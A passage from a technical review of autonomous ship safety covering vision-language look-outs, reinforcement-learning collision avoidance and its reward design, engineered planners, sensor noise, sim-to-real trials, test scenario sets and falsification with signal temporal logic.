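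The acceptable number of alarms also depends on what each one triggers. A ship could tolerate 144 alarms if each prompted a second, slower program to check again, but not if each caused an emergency stop in a shipping lane.

### Unfamiliar input and the design domain

The MASS Code calls for systems that can detect whether they are within their operational design domain (ODD). An out-of-distribution detector does not do this, because it checks whether an input is familiar to the network. A visibility sensor can help to check the ODD, but it cannot detect an unfamiliar input, as in the earlier case of the drifting oil drums.

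| | Input familiar to the network | Input unfamiliar to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | A tanker on a clear day | A capsized hull on the same clear day |
| Outside the ODD | Visibility of 1.5 nautical miles where the limit is 2, with plenty of fog in the training data | Heavy snow at night, which neither the ODD nor the training data covers |

A ship that strays a mile beyond its approved area leaves its operational design domain (ODD), even if its camera images look the same as before. Unfamiliar inputs do not always cause errors, since a network may well detect an unusual hull correctly.

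Under Bureau Veritas's definitions, a learned system is in its normal state only if it is inside its ODD and performing as intended, without failures or anomalies. A network that misses a capsized hull in sunshine has therefore left its normal state, even though every instrument that checks the ODD shows conditions within limits. The ship needs one monitor to detect when the system leaves its ODD and another to detect when it stops performing as intended.

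### A vision-language model as a second look-out

A monitor that flags a scene as "unfamiliar" does not explain what is wrong or what to do. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) tried to provide this information with vision-language models, large networks trained on images and text from the internet that can describe a picture and answer questions about it. Their training data may include diver's flags and burning boats even if a ship detector's does not. The study, published in December 2025, worked from the draft MASS Code and focused on the time between an alarm and a remote operator taking control.

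Their system, Semantic Lookout, runs once per alarm:

1. It takes one image from a forward-facing camera, and a segmentation network marks the water.
2. It draws many short, straight paths ahead of the vessel and discards any that touch something other than water or pass within 40 pixels of it.
3. It keeps up to 15 well-separated paths and prints their numbers on the image. Option 0 is to hold position.
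4. The model receives the numbered image and written instructions. It returns a few words each on what it has detected, what that implies and what to do, together with one number.
5. The vessel follows the chosen path at 1 knot. The operator's joystick takes effect at once.

If the model times out, returns an invalid answer or has no safe path to choose from, the vessel holds position. The model never commands the rudder directly, and it cannot produce a route across a pier as long as the water mask is correct.

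The test set contained 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire, and a sign such as "keep out". The flags and people were real, but an image generator added the fires and signs to real photographs. Christensen and colleagues first graded each model's written description from 0 to 1, with half the weight on recognising the hazard and a quarter each on its implications and the proposed action. The last column gives the distance covered during each delay at the 15-knot closing speed of the earlier example.

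| Model | Average delay | Score for understanding | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.5 s | 0.51 | 35 m |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.7 s | 0.83 | 44 m |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.1 s | 0.83 | 55 m |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.6 s | 0.77 | 120 m |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 30.0 s | 0.87 | 232 m |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.2 s | 0.87 | 457 m |

The extra minute of reasoning improved the answers very little. Another GPT-5 model graded them without knowing which company's model had written each one, but it could still have given higher scores to answers in a style like its own. The real scenes were harder than those with inserted hazards. About 64% of the answers about diver's flags and 30% of those about people in the water scored in the lowest quarter overall, compared with 1% of those about fires. Models often mistook a flag or a distant swimmer for a buoy. The researchers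 acknowledge that the inserted hazards may have been easier because they were more conspicuous.

Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. At least 11 people per scene marked which options were acceptable and which was best, and an option counted as acceptable if 60% of them agreed. The model answered three times, and the majority answer counted.

| Method | Choice acceptable (95% interval) | Choice among the best (95% interval) |
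|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 68% (52–80%) | 48% (33–63%) |
| Always hold position | 45% (31–60%) | 38% (24–53%) |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% (35–65%) | 13% (5–26%) |

The model did better than these fixed rules, but with 40 scenes the intervals overlap. The researchers also picked this model because it had scored highest on the same scenes. In about a third of the scenes, it chose an option that people had not accepted. Each call took about 16 seconds. A faster setting, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, took 6.7 seconds per call and made acceptable choices in 60% of scenes.

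Christensen and colleagues simulated the vessel's movement along the chosen path in the ten fire scenes. After one minute, the vessel was on average 3.5 metres further from the fire than at the start, while keeping course would have brought it 4.3 metres closer. One scene, with a gain of 19.5 metres, accounts for more than half of the total gain. Holding position would have left the distance unchanged, so the evidence that the model does better than stopping comes from only a few scenes.

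Finally, they ran the system five times on the milliAmpere, a 5-metre research vessel, with a diver's flag on a buoy. The model took about 30 seconds to choose a manoeuvre, the vessel carried it out, and a remote operator then took over and brought the vessel to the dock. The parts worked together, but a person triggered the alarm each time, so the runs did not test whether the vessel can notice the flag.

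The researchers tested an automatic alarm separately. A vision-language model describes each image in one sentence, and a second model converts the sentence into a list of numbers, $e$, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The alarm score is

$$s=1-\max_i\frac{e_i\cdot e}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert},$$

where the $e_i$ come from 1,000 ordinary images. An image sets off the alarm if its description is too unlike the most similar ordinary one. The method caught all ten artificial anomalies, which included a burning dock and floating containers, and raised false alarms on about 4% of 100 ordinary images. Ten out of ten is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 26%. If the describing model takes the flag for a plain buoy, the sentence will look ordinary and no alarm will follow.

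At one frame every two seconds, the slower end of the reported speed range, a 4% false-alarm rate means 288 alarms per four-hour watch. Almost all of these would send ordinary scenes to Semantic Lookout. Its 40 test scenes all contained a hazard, so it is unknown how often it would stop or turn a ship for no reason.

Christensen and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. It covers one sheltered harbour, a vessel starting from rest and a single forward camera, and does not include night, glare or rain. The model makes one choice and cannot revise it, and the best escape may lie outside the camera's view. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are likely to recognise more flags in less time. A large ship would also need a different fallback, because a loaded tanker cannot hold position within seconds as a 5-metre boat at 1 knot can.

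## Learned collision avoidance in simulation

Once an autonomous ship has detected the vessels around it, it must choose a manoeuvre. Researchers have trained many policies to do this by reinforcement learning, almost entirely in simulators. The policies usually reach their destination, but they collide far too often for use on a ship. In one large test on recorded traffic from the Singapore Strait, learned policies collided in 20% to 45% of voyages through anchorages. Adding a simple hand-written check cut this to between 1% and 3%.

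### The encounter as a learning problem

At each step the policy receives an observation and returns an action. A model of the ship's motion then calculates where the ship goes, and the simulator calculates the reward. This set-up is called a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and "partially observable" means that the policy receives sensor data instead of the true state.

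Studies of learned collision avoidance cover very different vessels and conditions. *JaxNaviSim* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2026) simulates large cargo ships and tankers steering through recorded traffic. *Robust Decision-Making for the Reactive Collision Avoidance of Autonomous Ships* (Lee, Theotokatos and Boulougouris, 2024) simulates a container ship with a noisy sensor. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) trains small boats whose tracking software estimates its own errors inaccurately. *Sim2Sea* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy for a real 17-ton vessel.

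| Study | Observation | Action | Own ship | Other vessels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | The goal and the recent motion of own ship and the ten nearest vessels within 1 nautical mile | A change of position and heading every 10 seconds | Moves as commanded, within loose limits | Recorded tracks, or copies of the policy |
| Lee and colleagues | 41 lidar distances, the noise level and own motion | A rudder angle of up to 10 degrees | A 175-metre container ship without wind or waves | One stationary obstacle |
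| Zhang and colleagues | Estimated positions and velocities | Thrust and turning force | A 2-metre boat | Three to ten, on straight courses |
| Cui and colleagues | Chart, satellite position, AIS and radar | One of 18 headings | Separate hull, propeller and rudder forces | Three on fixed loops and three stationary |

The motion model determines whether a manoeuvre that works in the simulator is possible for a ship. A simple one, the Nomoto model, adds a delay to the steering:

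$$T\dot r + r = K\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the rudder angle, $r$ the rate of turn, and $K$ and $T$ are constants for the ship. If $T$ is 30 seconds, the ship reaches 63% of its final rate of turn 30 seconds after the rudder moves. Pham and colleagues offer this model as an option, but their basic one has no such delay and even lets the policy shift a ship sideways, which a propeller and rudder cannot do.

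Training usually involves two networks, the policy and a "critic" that estimates the reward still to come from a given situation. If an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, training makes that action more likely. A popular algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how much each update changes the policy. With Zhang and colleagues' setting, raising an action's probability more than 15% above its previous value does not improve the training objective any further.

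### What the reward pays for

A typical reward for step $k$ is

$$r_k = w_p\,(d_{k-1}-d_k) - w_t - w_r\,\rho_k + e_k - w_c\,b_k.$$

Here $d_k$ is the distance to the goal, so the first term rewards progress, and $w_t$ is a small penalty for time. The term $\rho_k$ measures the risk of collision, usually from the closest point of approach. The term $e_k$ is a one-time reward at the end of the run, positive for arriving and negative for colliding. The term $b_k$ is 1 if the ship has broken a coded version of the COLREGs and 0 otherwise. The engineer chooses the weights $w$.

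Zhang and colleagues' reward function gives 30 points per metre of progress and 200 for arrival, and deducts 300 for a collision and 50 for running out of time. Its risk term covers vessels that will pass within 4 metres in the next 12 seconds. It also has small penalties for time, leaving the straight line and turning sharply, but no COLREGs term.

The progress rewards add up to $w_p$ times the total reduction in distance to the goal. Without discounting, every route that reaches the goal therefore receives the same total progress reward, and which route scores best depends on the other terms.

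The crossing encounter from the first section shows how this can go wrong. Own ship heads north at 12 knots, and the target approaches from starboard on a collision course. Suppose the goal is 8 nautical miles to the north. Arrival adds 100 points, each minute subtracts 1, and a collision subtracts 100 and ends the run. The progress and risk weights are zero.

Own ship can give way by turning 30 degrees to starboard and turning back halfway. It then passes well behind the target and arrives after 46.2 minutes. If it instead turns 10 degrees to port and back, it crosses the target's bow at a distance of about half a nautical mile and arrives after 40.6 minutes.

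| Reward | Passing behind | Cutting ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No COLREGs term | 53.8 | 59.4 |
| No COLREGs term, and cutting ahead causes a collision 1 time in 100 | 53.8 | 57.6 |
| 5 points off for a breach | 53.8 | 54.4 |
| 20 points off for a breach | 53.8 | 39.4 |

Without a COLREGs term in the reward, a policy scores higher by cutting ahead unless doing so causes a collision more than about 3 times in 100. A 5-point penalty for cutting ahead would not outweigh the time saved, which is worth 5.6 points. A very large penalty, such as 200 points, could again produce a policy that stops and never arrives.

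Some published reward functions penalise collisions only lightly. *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (2025) describes an experiment that gave 500 points for reaching the goal and deducted 100 for a collision. The policy succeeded in 57.2% of runs and collided in 42.8%, which still gives an average of 243 points from those two terms. The weights may not have caused the collisions, because most were with obstacles that appeared right in front of a vessel with little ability to turn.

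What a policy learns can also depend on whether a collision ends the run. In the Singapore study, the reward penalises collisions, but a run ends only when the ship arrives, leaves the region or runs out of time. A ship can therefore hit another, carry on and still receive the reward for arriving. When Pham and colleagues trained a policy with ordinary PPO and put copies of it in control of all qualifying vessels in a traffic lane west of Singapore, the vessels reached their goals in 99.5% of runs and collided in 56.2%. Unstable training may have contributed, but a policy could also learn to behave this way if the reward for arriving outweighed the penalty for a collision.

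Researchers have long treated keeping to the route and avoiding collisions as competing aims, as in *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The reward term for following the COLREGs is harder to design than the terms for either aim, because a single rudder command is rarely lawful or unlawful outside the context of the whole manoeuvre. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) describes one solution, which checks each stretch of the voyage against a formal version of the rules after a delay and penalises the policy for violations. This gives more frequent feedback than a single verdict at the end, but the training algorithm still has to determine which earlier command caused the penalty. The method also trains the policy on encounters in which an automatic search found it failing.

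### Engineered planners

A velocity-obstacle planner needs no training. It treats own ship as a point and draws a circle around the target, with a radius $R$ equal to the distance it wants to keep. If the target is at distance $d$, own ship will enter the circle whenever its velocity relative to the target points within an angle

$$\alpha=\arcsin(R/d)$$

of the target. In the worked encounter, $d$ is 5 nautical miles. With $R$ at 1 mile, $\alpha$ is 11.5 degrees. If the target's position may be wrong by a quarter of a mile, the planner can add this to $R$, which widens the angle to 14.5 degrees.

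*COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, published in March 2026, builds on this method. For each nearby vessel, the planner replaces the forbidden cone with a straight boundary on one side, chosen so that own ship turns the way the rules require. It then selects the remaining velocity closest to the desired course and speed. The planner also guards against running onto sandbanks, which many simulators leave out, by covering shallow water with circles and treating them as stationary obstacles. In two examples, the circles covered 23% to 33% more area than the shallows, so they block some safe water.

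The researchers simulated two encounters near shallows, one with a head-on vessel and one with both a head-on and a crossing vessel. Own ship stayed at least 552 metres from other vessels in the first and 597 metres in the second. It sailed about 7.8 kilometres to reach a goal 7 kilometres away. The planner chose each velocity in under 6 milliseconds. The study tested only these two runs, both against vessels on straight courses, and did not compare the planner with a learned policy. If no velocity satisfies all the constraints, the planner orders the ship to stop, but a large ship can't stop quickly, and stopping may not make it safe.

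Model predictive control accounts more fully for how the ship moves. At every step it uses a motion model to search for the sequence of commands that minimises an objective function over the next few seconds or minutes. The ship carries out only the first command, and the search starts again with fresh data. Badly chosen weights in the objective function can favour cutting ahead, just as a badly designed reward can. But an engineer can inspect the predicted path before the ship turns, and can forbid an outcome instead of penalising it.

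Evidence from tests at sea is also limited for these planners. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning based Integrated Decision Making and Control* (2024) cites field experiments with a COLREGs-compliant predictive controller, but the experiments covered only two-vessel encounters.

### How learned and engineered methods compare

Cui and colleagues compared four methods in two simulated scenes, a stretch of coast with fish farms and a port with a narrow entrance. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision.

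| Method | Coast | Port |
|---|---|---|
| Sim2Sea: learned, with a velocity-obstacle filter on its actions | 93% | 90% |
| Learned, with COLREGs in the reward | 83% | 77% |
| Learned, with velocity obstacles in the reward | 77% | 47% |
| Velocity obstacles alone | 70% | 67% |

The plain velocity-obstacle controller beat one of the learned policies in the port and had the lowest average run length in both scenes. Cui and colleagues attribute the controller's failures to ignoring the vessel's momentum and the delay in its controls. They report ten runs per scene for this controller, but 67% is not a possible result from ten runs. All the percentages are consistent with 30 runs. If there were 30, Sim2Sea's lead over the controller is only seven runs in each scene.

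Zhang and colleagues found a much wider gap. Their learned policy succeeded in 91.4% of runs with three to six other boats, while a predictive controller succeeded in 33.6% and collided in 61.3%. The controller took 298 milliseconds per decision, although the boat needed a new command every 100 milliseconds. This delay matters for 2-metre boats in a square 32 metres wide, but would hardly matter for a ship 20 minutes from its closest approach to another vessel. The result may also depend on how much effort went into tuning the controller, so it is weak evidence against predictive control on ships.

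The Singapore study has far more data, with 7,600 test voyages in the anchorage below. It starts from a policy that imitates recorded ship movements.

| Policy | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded ships | 89.4% | 20.4% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning in the simulator | 92.5% | 21.3% |
| The learned method with the most arrivals | 96.7% | 20.5% |
| Imitation plus a rule-based check | 89.6% | 1.1% |

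More learning increased arrivals but did not reduce collisions. A simple check did reduce them. It projects the positions of nearby vessels a short time ahead, assuming constant course and speed, and tests whether any hulls would overlap. If so, it replaces the policy's commands with a slowdown, a turn or another short path towards the goal.

The recorded ships do not react to own ship, so some of the collisions might not have happened in real traffic. This can explain only a small part of the total, because about five in six of the original collisions were with anchored ships, which would not have moved out of the way. That share follows from the effect of the check, which removed 98% of the collisions with anchored ships, 76% of those with moving ships and 94.5% overall.

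The check stops reducing collisions when random errors in each position reach 10 metres, which is about the accuracy of AIS. If software calculates speed from two positions taken 10 seconds apart, independent errors of that size make the speed wrong by around 2.7 knots. A tracker that smooths successive positions would reduce this error, and a ship could not rely on the check without one.

In all three studies, a learned policy combined with an engineered check performed best. To find out what the learning contributes, researchers would need to run the same check with an ordinary course-keeping controller. All the collision rates come from deliberately crowded scenes, so they are useful for comparing methods but not for predicting how often a ship would collide on a voyage.

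### Policies that allow for sensor noise

Lee and colleagues tested whether a policy can be more careful when its sensor is less reliable. Their container ship follows a straight line towards a stationary circular obstacle with a radius of 100 metres, which its lidar can detect from 1,341 metres away. In each training run, the simulator added random errors to the lidar distances, with a variance of up to 25 square metres, or a typical error of up to 5 metres. They trained two policies, only one of which received this variance as an input.

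The table shows the smallest distance the lidar measured to the obstacle. The lidar is amidships, so a distance below 12.7 metres, half the ship's width, counts as a collision.

| Noise variance | Typical error | Variance supplied | Variance not supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m² | 0 m | 40.4 m | 31.8 m |
| 20 m² | 4.5 m | 42.9 m | 19.6 m |
| 40 m² | 6.3 m | 53.6 m | 14.5 m |
| 50 m² | 7.1 m | 58.1 m | 11.4 m |

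As the noise increased, the first policy gave the obstacle more room, while the second came closer to it. Lee and colleagues describe the first as robust up to a variance of 58 square metres and the second up to 44, which are 132% and 76% above the training maximum. These limits correspond to typical errors of 7.6 and 6.6 metres, so the percentages exaggerate the gap.

However, the two policies reached their limits by failing in different ways. The second came too close to the obstacle. The first strayed more than 12.7 metres from its route before it had detected anything, but it was still passing the obstacle at a growing distance. A ship can usually tolerate that much deviation in open water, so comparing the two percentages understates the safety benefit of supplying the variance.

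The benefit depends on the variance being accurate. Lee and colleagues also tested the policy with a stated variance that did not match the real noise. The size of the manoeuvre depended on the stated variance, while the real noise mainly made the rudder commands more erratic. If a ship's lidar were badly degraded but its software reported a good one, the ship would therefore pass as close as if the sensor were perfect. The evidence is also limited to one trained policy of each kind and one stationary obstacle, with no wind or waves. Even without noise, the better policy left under 30 metres between the ship's side and the obstacle, much less than a careful officer would accept for a 175-metre ship with room to turn.

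Zhang and colleagues address the case in which the stated error is wrong. Their boat tracks others with a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts each target's position, corrects the prediction with the next measurement and reports how large its own error should be. If the measurements keep landing further from the predictions than the reported error allows, the report is too optimistic. The software uses these differences to estimate the real error and calculates a trust factor,

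$$t=\frac{1}{1+\lVert P^{f}-P^{m}\rVert},$$

where $P^{f}$ is the error the filter reports and $P^{m}$ the estimate of the real one, both in scaled units. If the two agree, $t$ is 1. A difference of 1 gives 0.5, and a difference of 4 gives 0.2.

Training weights the critic's errors by $t$, so the critic learns less from moments when the tracks were unreliable. In operation, a separate safety layer enlarges the forbidden zone around each target to cover both error estimates. The layer adds a pull to starboard in head-on and give-way encounters, then makes the smallest change to the policy's command that satisfies its safety constraints. Zhang and colleagues prove a safety property of this layer for a single target under stated assumptions.

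The study tested the training method by making the measurements suddenly worse for 3 seconds in each run. The real variance rose to 100 times the value the filter assumed, and the positions were 2 seconds out of date. The policy trained with trust factors succeeded in 91.4% of runs, against 86.1% for a similar policy trained without them. With five training runs of each, this difference is not statistically significant, so the study does not establish that the trust factor itself helps.

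The evidence for the safety layer is better. In scenes with three to ten other boats, the layer raised the success rate from 83.6% to 93.6%. With ten boats, more than in the policy's training, the rate was 82.0%, compared with 68.5% for a simpler safety layer based on velocity obstacles.

The boat could succeed without following the COLREGs. Zhang and colleagues counted a head-on or give-way encounter as compliant if the boat made a timely and substantial manoeuvre, kept a safe distance and passed on the proper side. With the safety layer, only 52.3% of encounters met that standard, up from 49.0% without it. A developer who reported only the success rate would hide how often the boat failed to comply.

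### From the simulator to a real vessel

A policy trained in a simulator can learn to exploit details that do not hold at sea. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies those details from run to run so that the policy cannot depend on any one version. Cui and colleagues slightly disturbed the sensor data and the commands, and gave each run a current with a random direction and strength. During the run, the current's strength fluctuated between 80% and 100% of its peak, plus small random disturbances.

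The policy receives a map-like image of the surroundings and a short history of observations, from which it can infer the effects of momentum and current. A velocity-obstacle filter removes any heading that would lead to a collision within about five steps, and it roughly halved the training needed. At one step per second and 10 knots, five steps cover only 26 metres. That distance may be enough for a 17-ton boat with jet propulsion, but it is far too short for a cargo ship.

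They then installed the policy on such a boat without further training. The policy chose a heading once a second while the boat held a fixed speed of 10 knots, and ordinary control software turned the heading into throttle and rudder commands. An operator on board could take over at any time. The coastline and stationary obstacles were virtual, copied from the simulator onto open water, while the system detected real vessels through AIS.

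Cui and colleagues report that the boat reached its goals smoothly and without collisions. It weaved when the policy was trained without randomisation, and it steered erratically and collided, presumably with virtual obstacles, when the policy lacked the history of observations. This is good evidence that both features help a policy steer a real hull in real currents.

The trial is much weaker evidence about avoiding other ships. Cui and colleagues do not state how many runs they made, how many real vessels the boat met or how close it came to them. The reward they describe has no COLREGs term, and they did not measure compliance with those rules. The boat did not have to detect the shore, because it was virtual. The policy's input might not have included small craft without AIS.

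### What the simulated sea leaves out

The moving vessels in these simulators mostly follow fixed paths, whatever own ship does. Under Rule 17, the stand-on vessel at first holds its course and speed. A policy that does this in training can stay on a collision course, because a vessel on a fixed path never gives way. Training therefore rewards early action even when own ship should hold its course. At sea, own ship could then turn just as the other ship begins its own turn.

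Real mariners also give way late, turn the wrong way or ignore the rules. If every simulated ship runs a copy of the policy, the ships react to one another, but not as real mariners would, because they all follow the same policy. When two ships meet head-on and both turn to port, they pass safely, and a reward without a COLREGs term scores this as highly as the starboard turns the rules require. Copies of one policy could therefore learn to turn to port and never collide with one another, but a human officer would turn to starboard. Training the policy to imitate recorded traffic makes this less likely, but the policy then also copies whatever breaches are common in the local traffic.

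Officers sometimes agree by radio how their ships will pass, for instance that one will cross ahead of the other. A policy that does not account for the call may then make the standard turn when the other officer expects it to hold its course. The simulated ships in *Multiple Ships Cooperative Navigation and Collision Avoidance using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) exchange messages while avoiding each other, and a ship that has to stand on can still send one. But the ships learn to use these messages among themselves, so the result does not show that a policy could reach an agreement with a person by radio.

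Many simulators also supply perfect tracks of the other vessels. Lee and colleagues found that earlier studies had mostly assumed complete information or ideal sensors, or had dealt with noise only by filtering it out. *Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Autonomous Shipping* (2024) points out that information is incomplete on inland waterways, where smaller vessels often do not share their position and speed. Adding noise is an improvement, but it only changes the reported positions of vessels the software has already detected. The camera networks discussed earlier sometimes miss a boat entirely, so the policy cannot respond to it. A simulation could reproduce these misses by deleting targets for long periods, small boats more often than large ones. The Strathclyde, credibility and Sim2Sea studies do not report such a test.

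Finally, every reward or compliance score depends on an interpretation of the COLREGs. Rule 14 does not give an angle for "head-on", and researchers have used both 5 and 15 degrees either side of the bow. Suppose a ship is approaching from 10 degrees to port on a nearly opposite course. The encounter is head-on under the 15-degree limit, so both ships should turn to starboard, but it is a crossing under the 5-degree limit, so own ship should hold its course. A policy trained with one limit would fail this encounter in a test that used the other.

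"Ample time" is just as open to interpretation. The safety reward in *Realistic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous and Sustainable Marine Vessel Navigation* (2026) covers at most the next 15 minutes, so the worked encounter would not count as a risk for the first five minutes. In *IoT-Enabled Autonomous Maritime Navigation in Smart Ports* (2026), the reward for following the rules applies only once another vessel has entered a zone around own ship, and the points depend on which sector it is in. Both choices are workable, but they train a ship to give way at different moments, and a flag state could not tell from a high compliance rate under either one whether an experienced officer would have turned sooner.

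## Searching for failures in simulation

Before a flag state accepts a learned collision-avoidance policy, someone must judge how it will behave in untested encounters. Testers can easily generate encounters in simulation and use them in two ways. They can run many ordinary encounters and count the failures, which supports a failure rate but takes an enormous number of runs. Or they can search for encounters in which the system fails, which finds faults much sooner but does not by itself give a failure rate.

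### How many encounters a claim needs

The $3/p$ rule derived earlier for software standards also applies to simulated encounters, as long as they are independent. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 encounters takes about 300,000 encounters without a failure. A ship that meets ten other vessels a day would need 82 years to have that many. In simulation, 300,000 encounters of 20 minutes each amount to 100,000 hours, but 64 processors each running 100 times faster than real time could finish them in about 16 hours.

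One failure among the runs raises the number of encounters required from $3/p$ to about $4.7/p$, or 474,000. If the developer retrains the network to remove the fault, the count of encounters restarts from zero.

By the same rule, 55 clean runs support only a failure rate below about 5.5%, or one encounter in 18. Even that assumes that the tester drew the 55 at random from the encounters the ship will meet. Hand-picked scenarios don't satisfy this condition. The failure rate on a route is

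$$p=\sum_k w_k f_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the share of encounters of kind $k$ and $f_k$ is how often the system fails in them. A hand-picked set contains no information about the shares, and it may leave out some kinds altogether. Suppose that every target in a set of 55 holds its course, and that the system always fails when a target turns late. If late turns make up a tenth of real encounters, the system passes all 55 tests and fails one encounter in ten at sea.

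Choosing difficult scenarios does not solve this, because different situations are difficult for people and for software. Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues point out in *Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance* that an automated system may be unable to solve a situation that human navigators handle easily.

### The scenario sets in use

The oldest commonly used set of test situations dates from 1987, when the Japanese researcher Hayama Imazu proposed 22 in which own ship meets one, two or three others. Researchers still use it for new kinds of system, such as *CORALL*, a navigator built on a language model, which was tested on all 22. Pedersen and colleagues at DNV criticise the set because the positions, courses and speeds are fixed, although a small change in any of them can completely change what a system does. They also object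 that when several ships are involved, all of them would collide at the same point at the same moment, which is unlikely in real traffic.

Their replacement has 55 situations with up to three target ships, chosen after a study of past traffic, interviews with navigators and an analysis of how the COLREGs interact. In one of them, own ship has to give way to a vessel 45 degrees to starboard, 19 minutes from collision, and stand on for another approaching from port, 16 minutes away. Any turn to give way to the first vessel breaks the duty to hold course for the second, so the system has to find an acceptable compromise.

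DNV designed the set for quick "pre-screening". A system that fails any of the 55 needs a software update before testing continues, while passing them all only qualifies it for more testing. Every target is on an exact collision course, so the set doesn't test whether a system can tell a real risk from a vessel that will pass half a mile away. An accompanying program, Ship Traffic Generator, can produce unlimited variants, including ones with near misses or shallow water.

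The situations are public, and DNV's *maritime-schema* provides a free file format for them, so results can be compared. However, developers can adjust a system until it passes these particular situations.

Scenarios drawn from AIS records come closest to the random sample that the formula requires, since encounters appear in them roughly as often as they occur at sea. But the records omit small craft without transmitters and contain few dangerous encounters. In most recorded encounters, the officers had already acted to avoid each other, so replaying the tracks also replays their avoidance manoeuvres.

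*Development of collision-case-based testing scenarios for validating autonomous ship collision-avoidance algorithms* (Lee, Namgung and Kim, 2025) builds its tests from real collisions. Bolbot, Gkerekos and colleagues used Sobol sequences, which spread test points evenly over the possible speeds and positions, and clustering, which groups similar scenarios. No international standard exists for choosing among these approaches. Work on an ISO guideline for generating such scenarios began only in May 2026, according to *Ships and marine technology*, a project page of the German standards body DIN.

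### The MARIN campaign of October 2026

The most prominent recent use of the 55 situations was at MARIN, the Maritime Research Institute Netherlands. MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (2026) reported on 9 October that the company Robosys had tested its navigation software in all of them in MARIN's simulator. The tests also included fishing vessels, navigation close to shore, random encounters, cases written by experts, and dense traffic derived from AIS. The assessment covered safety, compliance with the COLREGs, and how well the vessel resumed its mission after a manoeuvre.

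The report does not give the scores MARIN obtained, the number of runs, the number of collisions or the score that would count as a pass, so an outside reader cannot tell how well the software did. The headline uses the word "validates", but the article describes MARIN's testbed as one that will be able to validate such systems "once mature". MARIN's *Autonomy testbed for USVs* (2026), published in May, calls the testbed a proof of concept. One aim of that project was to find out whether its scores were specific and explainable enough.

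The evaluation was independent in that DNV wrote the 55 situations and MARIN did the scoring, but MARIN and Robosys have worked together since 2018. Unmanned Systems Technology (2023) reported that a joint project had used an earlier version of the software, Voyager 100, as the reference for comparing other systems, and that MARIN chose it in 2020 as the benchmark for its testing. A product has an advantage over competitors if its predecessor helped to define good performance.

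It is also unclear how much the campaign tested machine learning. Uncrewed Systems Technology's *AI boosts collision tests* mentions collision-avoidance algorithms "developed using simulation and digital twin technology", which could mean a trained policy or a hand-written planner tuned in a simulator.

### Turning a rule into a score

Falsification is an automated search for scenarios in which a system breaks a stated requirement. It has four steps:

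1. An engineer writes the requirement in a formal language.
2. The simulator runs one scenario, and a program calculates how close the system came to breaking the requirement.
3. An optimiser uses that score to choose a scenario that is likely to score lower.
4. The loop repeats until the score falls below zero, which means a breach, or the budget runs out.

The usual language for stating requirements is signal temporal logic. It combines simple comparisons, such as "distance is at least 0.5 nautical miles", with "and", "or", "not" and two operators for time. $\mathbf{G}$ means that a condition holds at every moment in an interval, and $\mathbf{F}$ means that it holds at some moment in the interval. Each run gets a score, called robustness, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it does not.

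Take the worked crossing encounter, with own ship heading north at 12 knots and the target approaching from starboard at 9. A small requirement might be that own ship turns at least 20 degrees to starboard within 2 minutes and stays at least 0.5 nautical miles from the target for half an hour:

$$\varphi=\mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}(c\ge 20)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}(d\ge 0.5),$$

where $c$ is the change of course to starboard in degrees and $d$ the distance in nautical miles. To calculate the score, "at some moment" becomes a maximum over time, while "at every moment" and "and" become minimums:

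$$\rho=\min\left(\max_{0\le t\le 2}\frac{c(t)-20}{20},\;\min_{0\le t\le 30}\frac{d(t)-0.5}{0.5}\right).$$

Dividing by 20 and 0.5 puts the two parts on a common scale, and the program cuts each off at −1 and 1.

Suppose the system under test immediately turns 30 degrees to starboard and then holds that course whatever happens. The optimiser can change only the speed to which the target slows just after the turn.

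| Target's new speed | Smallest distance | Score for the turn | Score for distance | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 knots (no change) | 1.58 nautical miles | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 knots | 1.06 nautical miles | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 knots | 0.61 nautical miles | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 knots | 0.35 nautical miles | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 2 knots | 0.06 nautical miles | 0.50 | −0.87 | −0.87 |

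A pass-or-fail test would return "pass" for the first three rows and give no information about where to search next. The score drops between 6 and 4 knots, so the optimiser tries slower targets and soon finds the fault, which is that the system never checks the target again after turning.

One difficulty in this example is that the overall score stays at 0.50 between 9 and about 4.6 knots. The overall score is the minimum of the component scores, and the turn has the lowest score in that range, so the shrinking distance has no effect. An optimiser that starts there gets no guidance, so the choice of scale affects whether it finds a failure. Another difficulty is deciding who is at fault. The target is the stand-on vessel and should keep its speed under Rule 17, so a developer could blame the near-collision on the target. A flag state could reply that ships do slow down at sea and that own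 ship should have detected the change.

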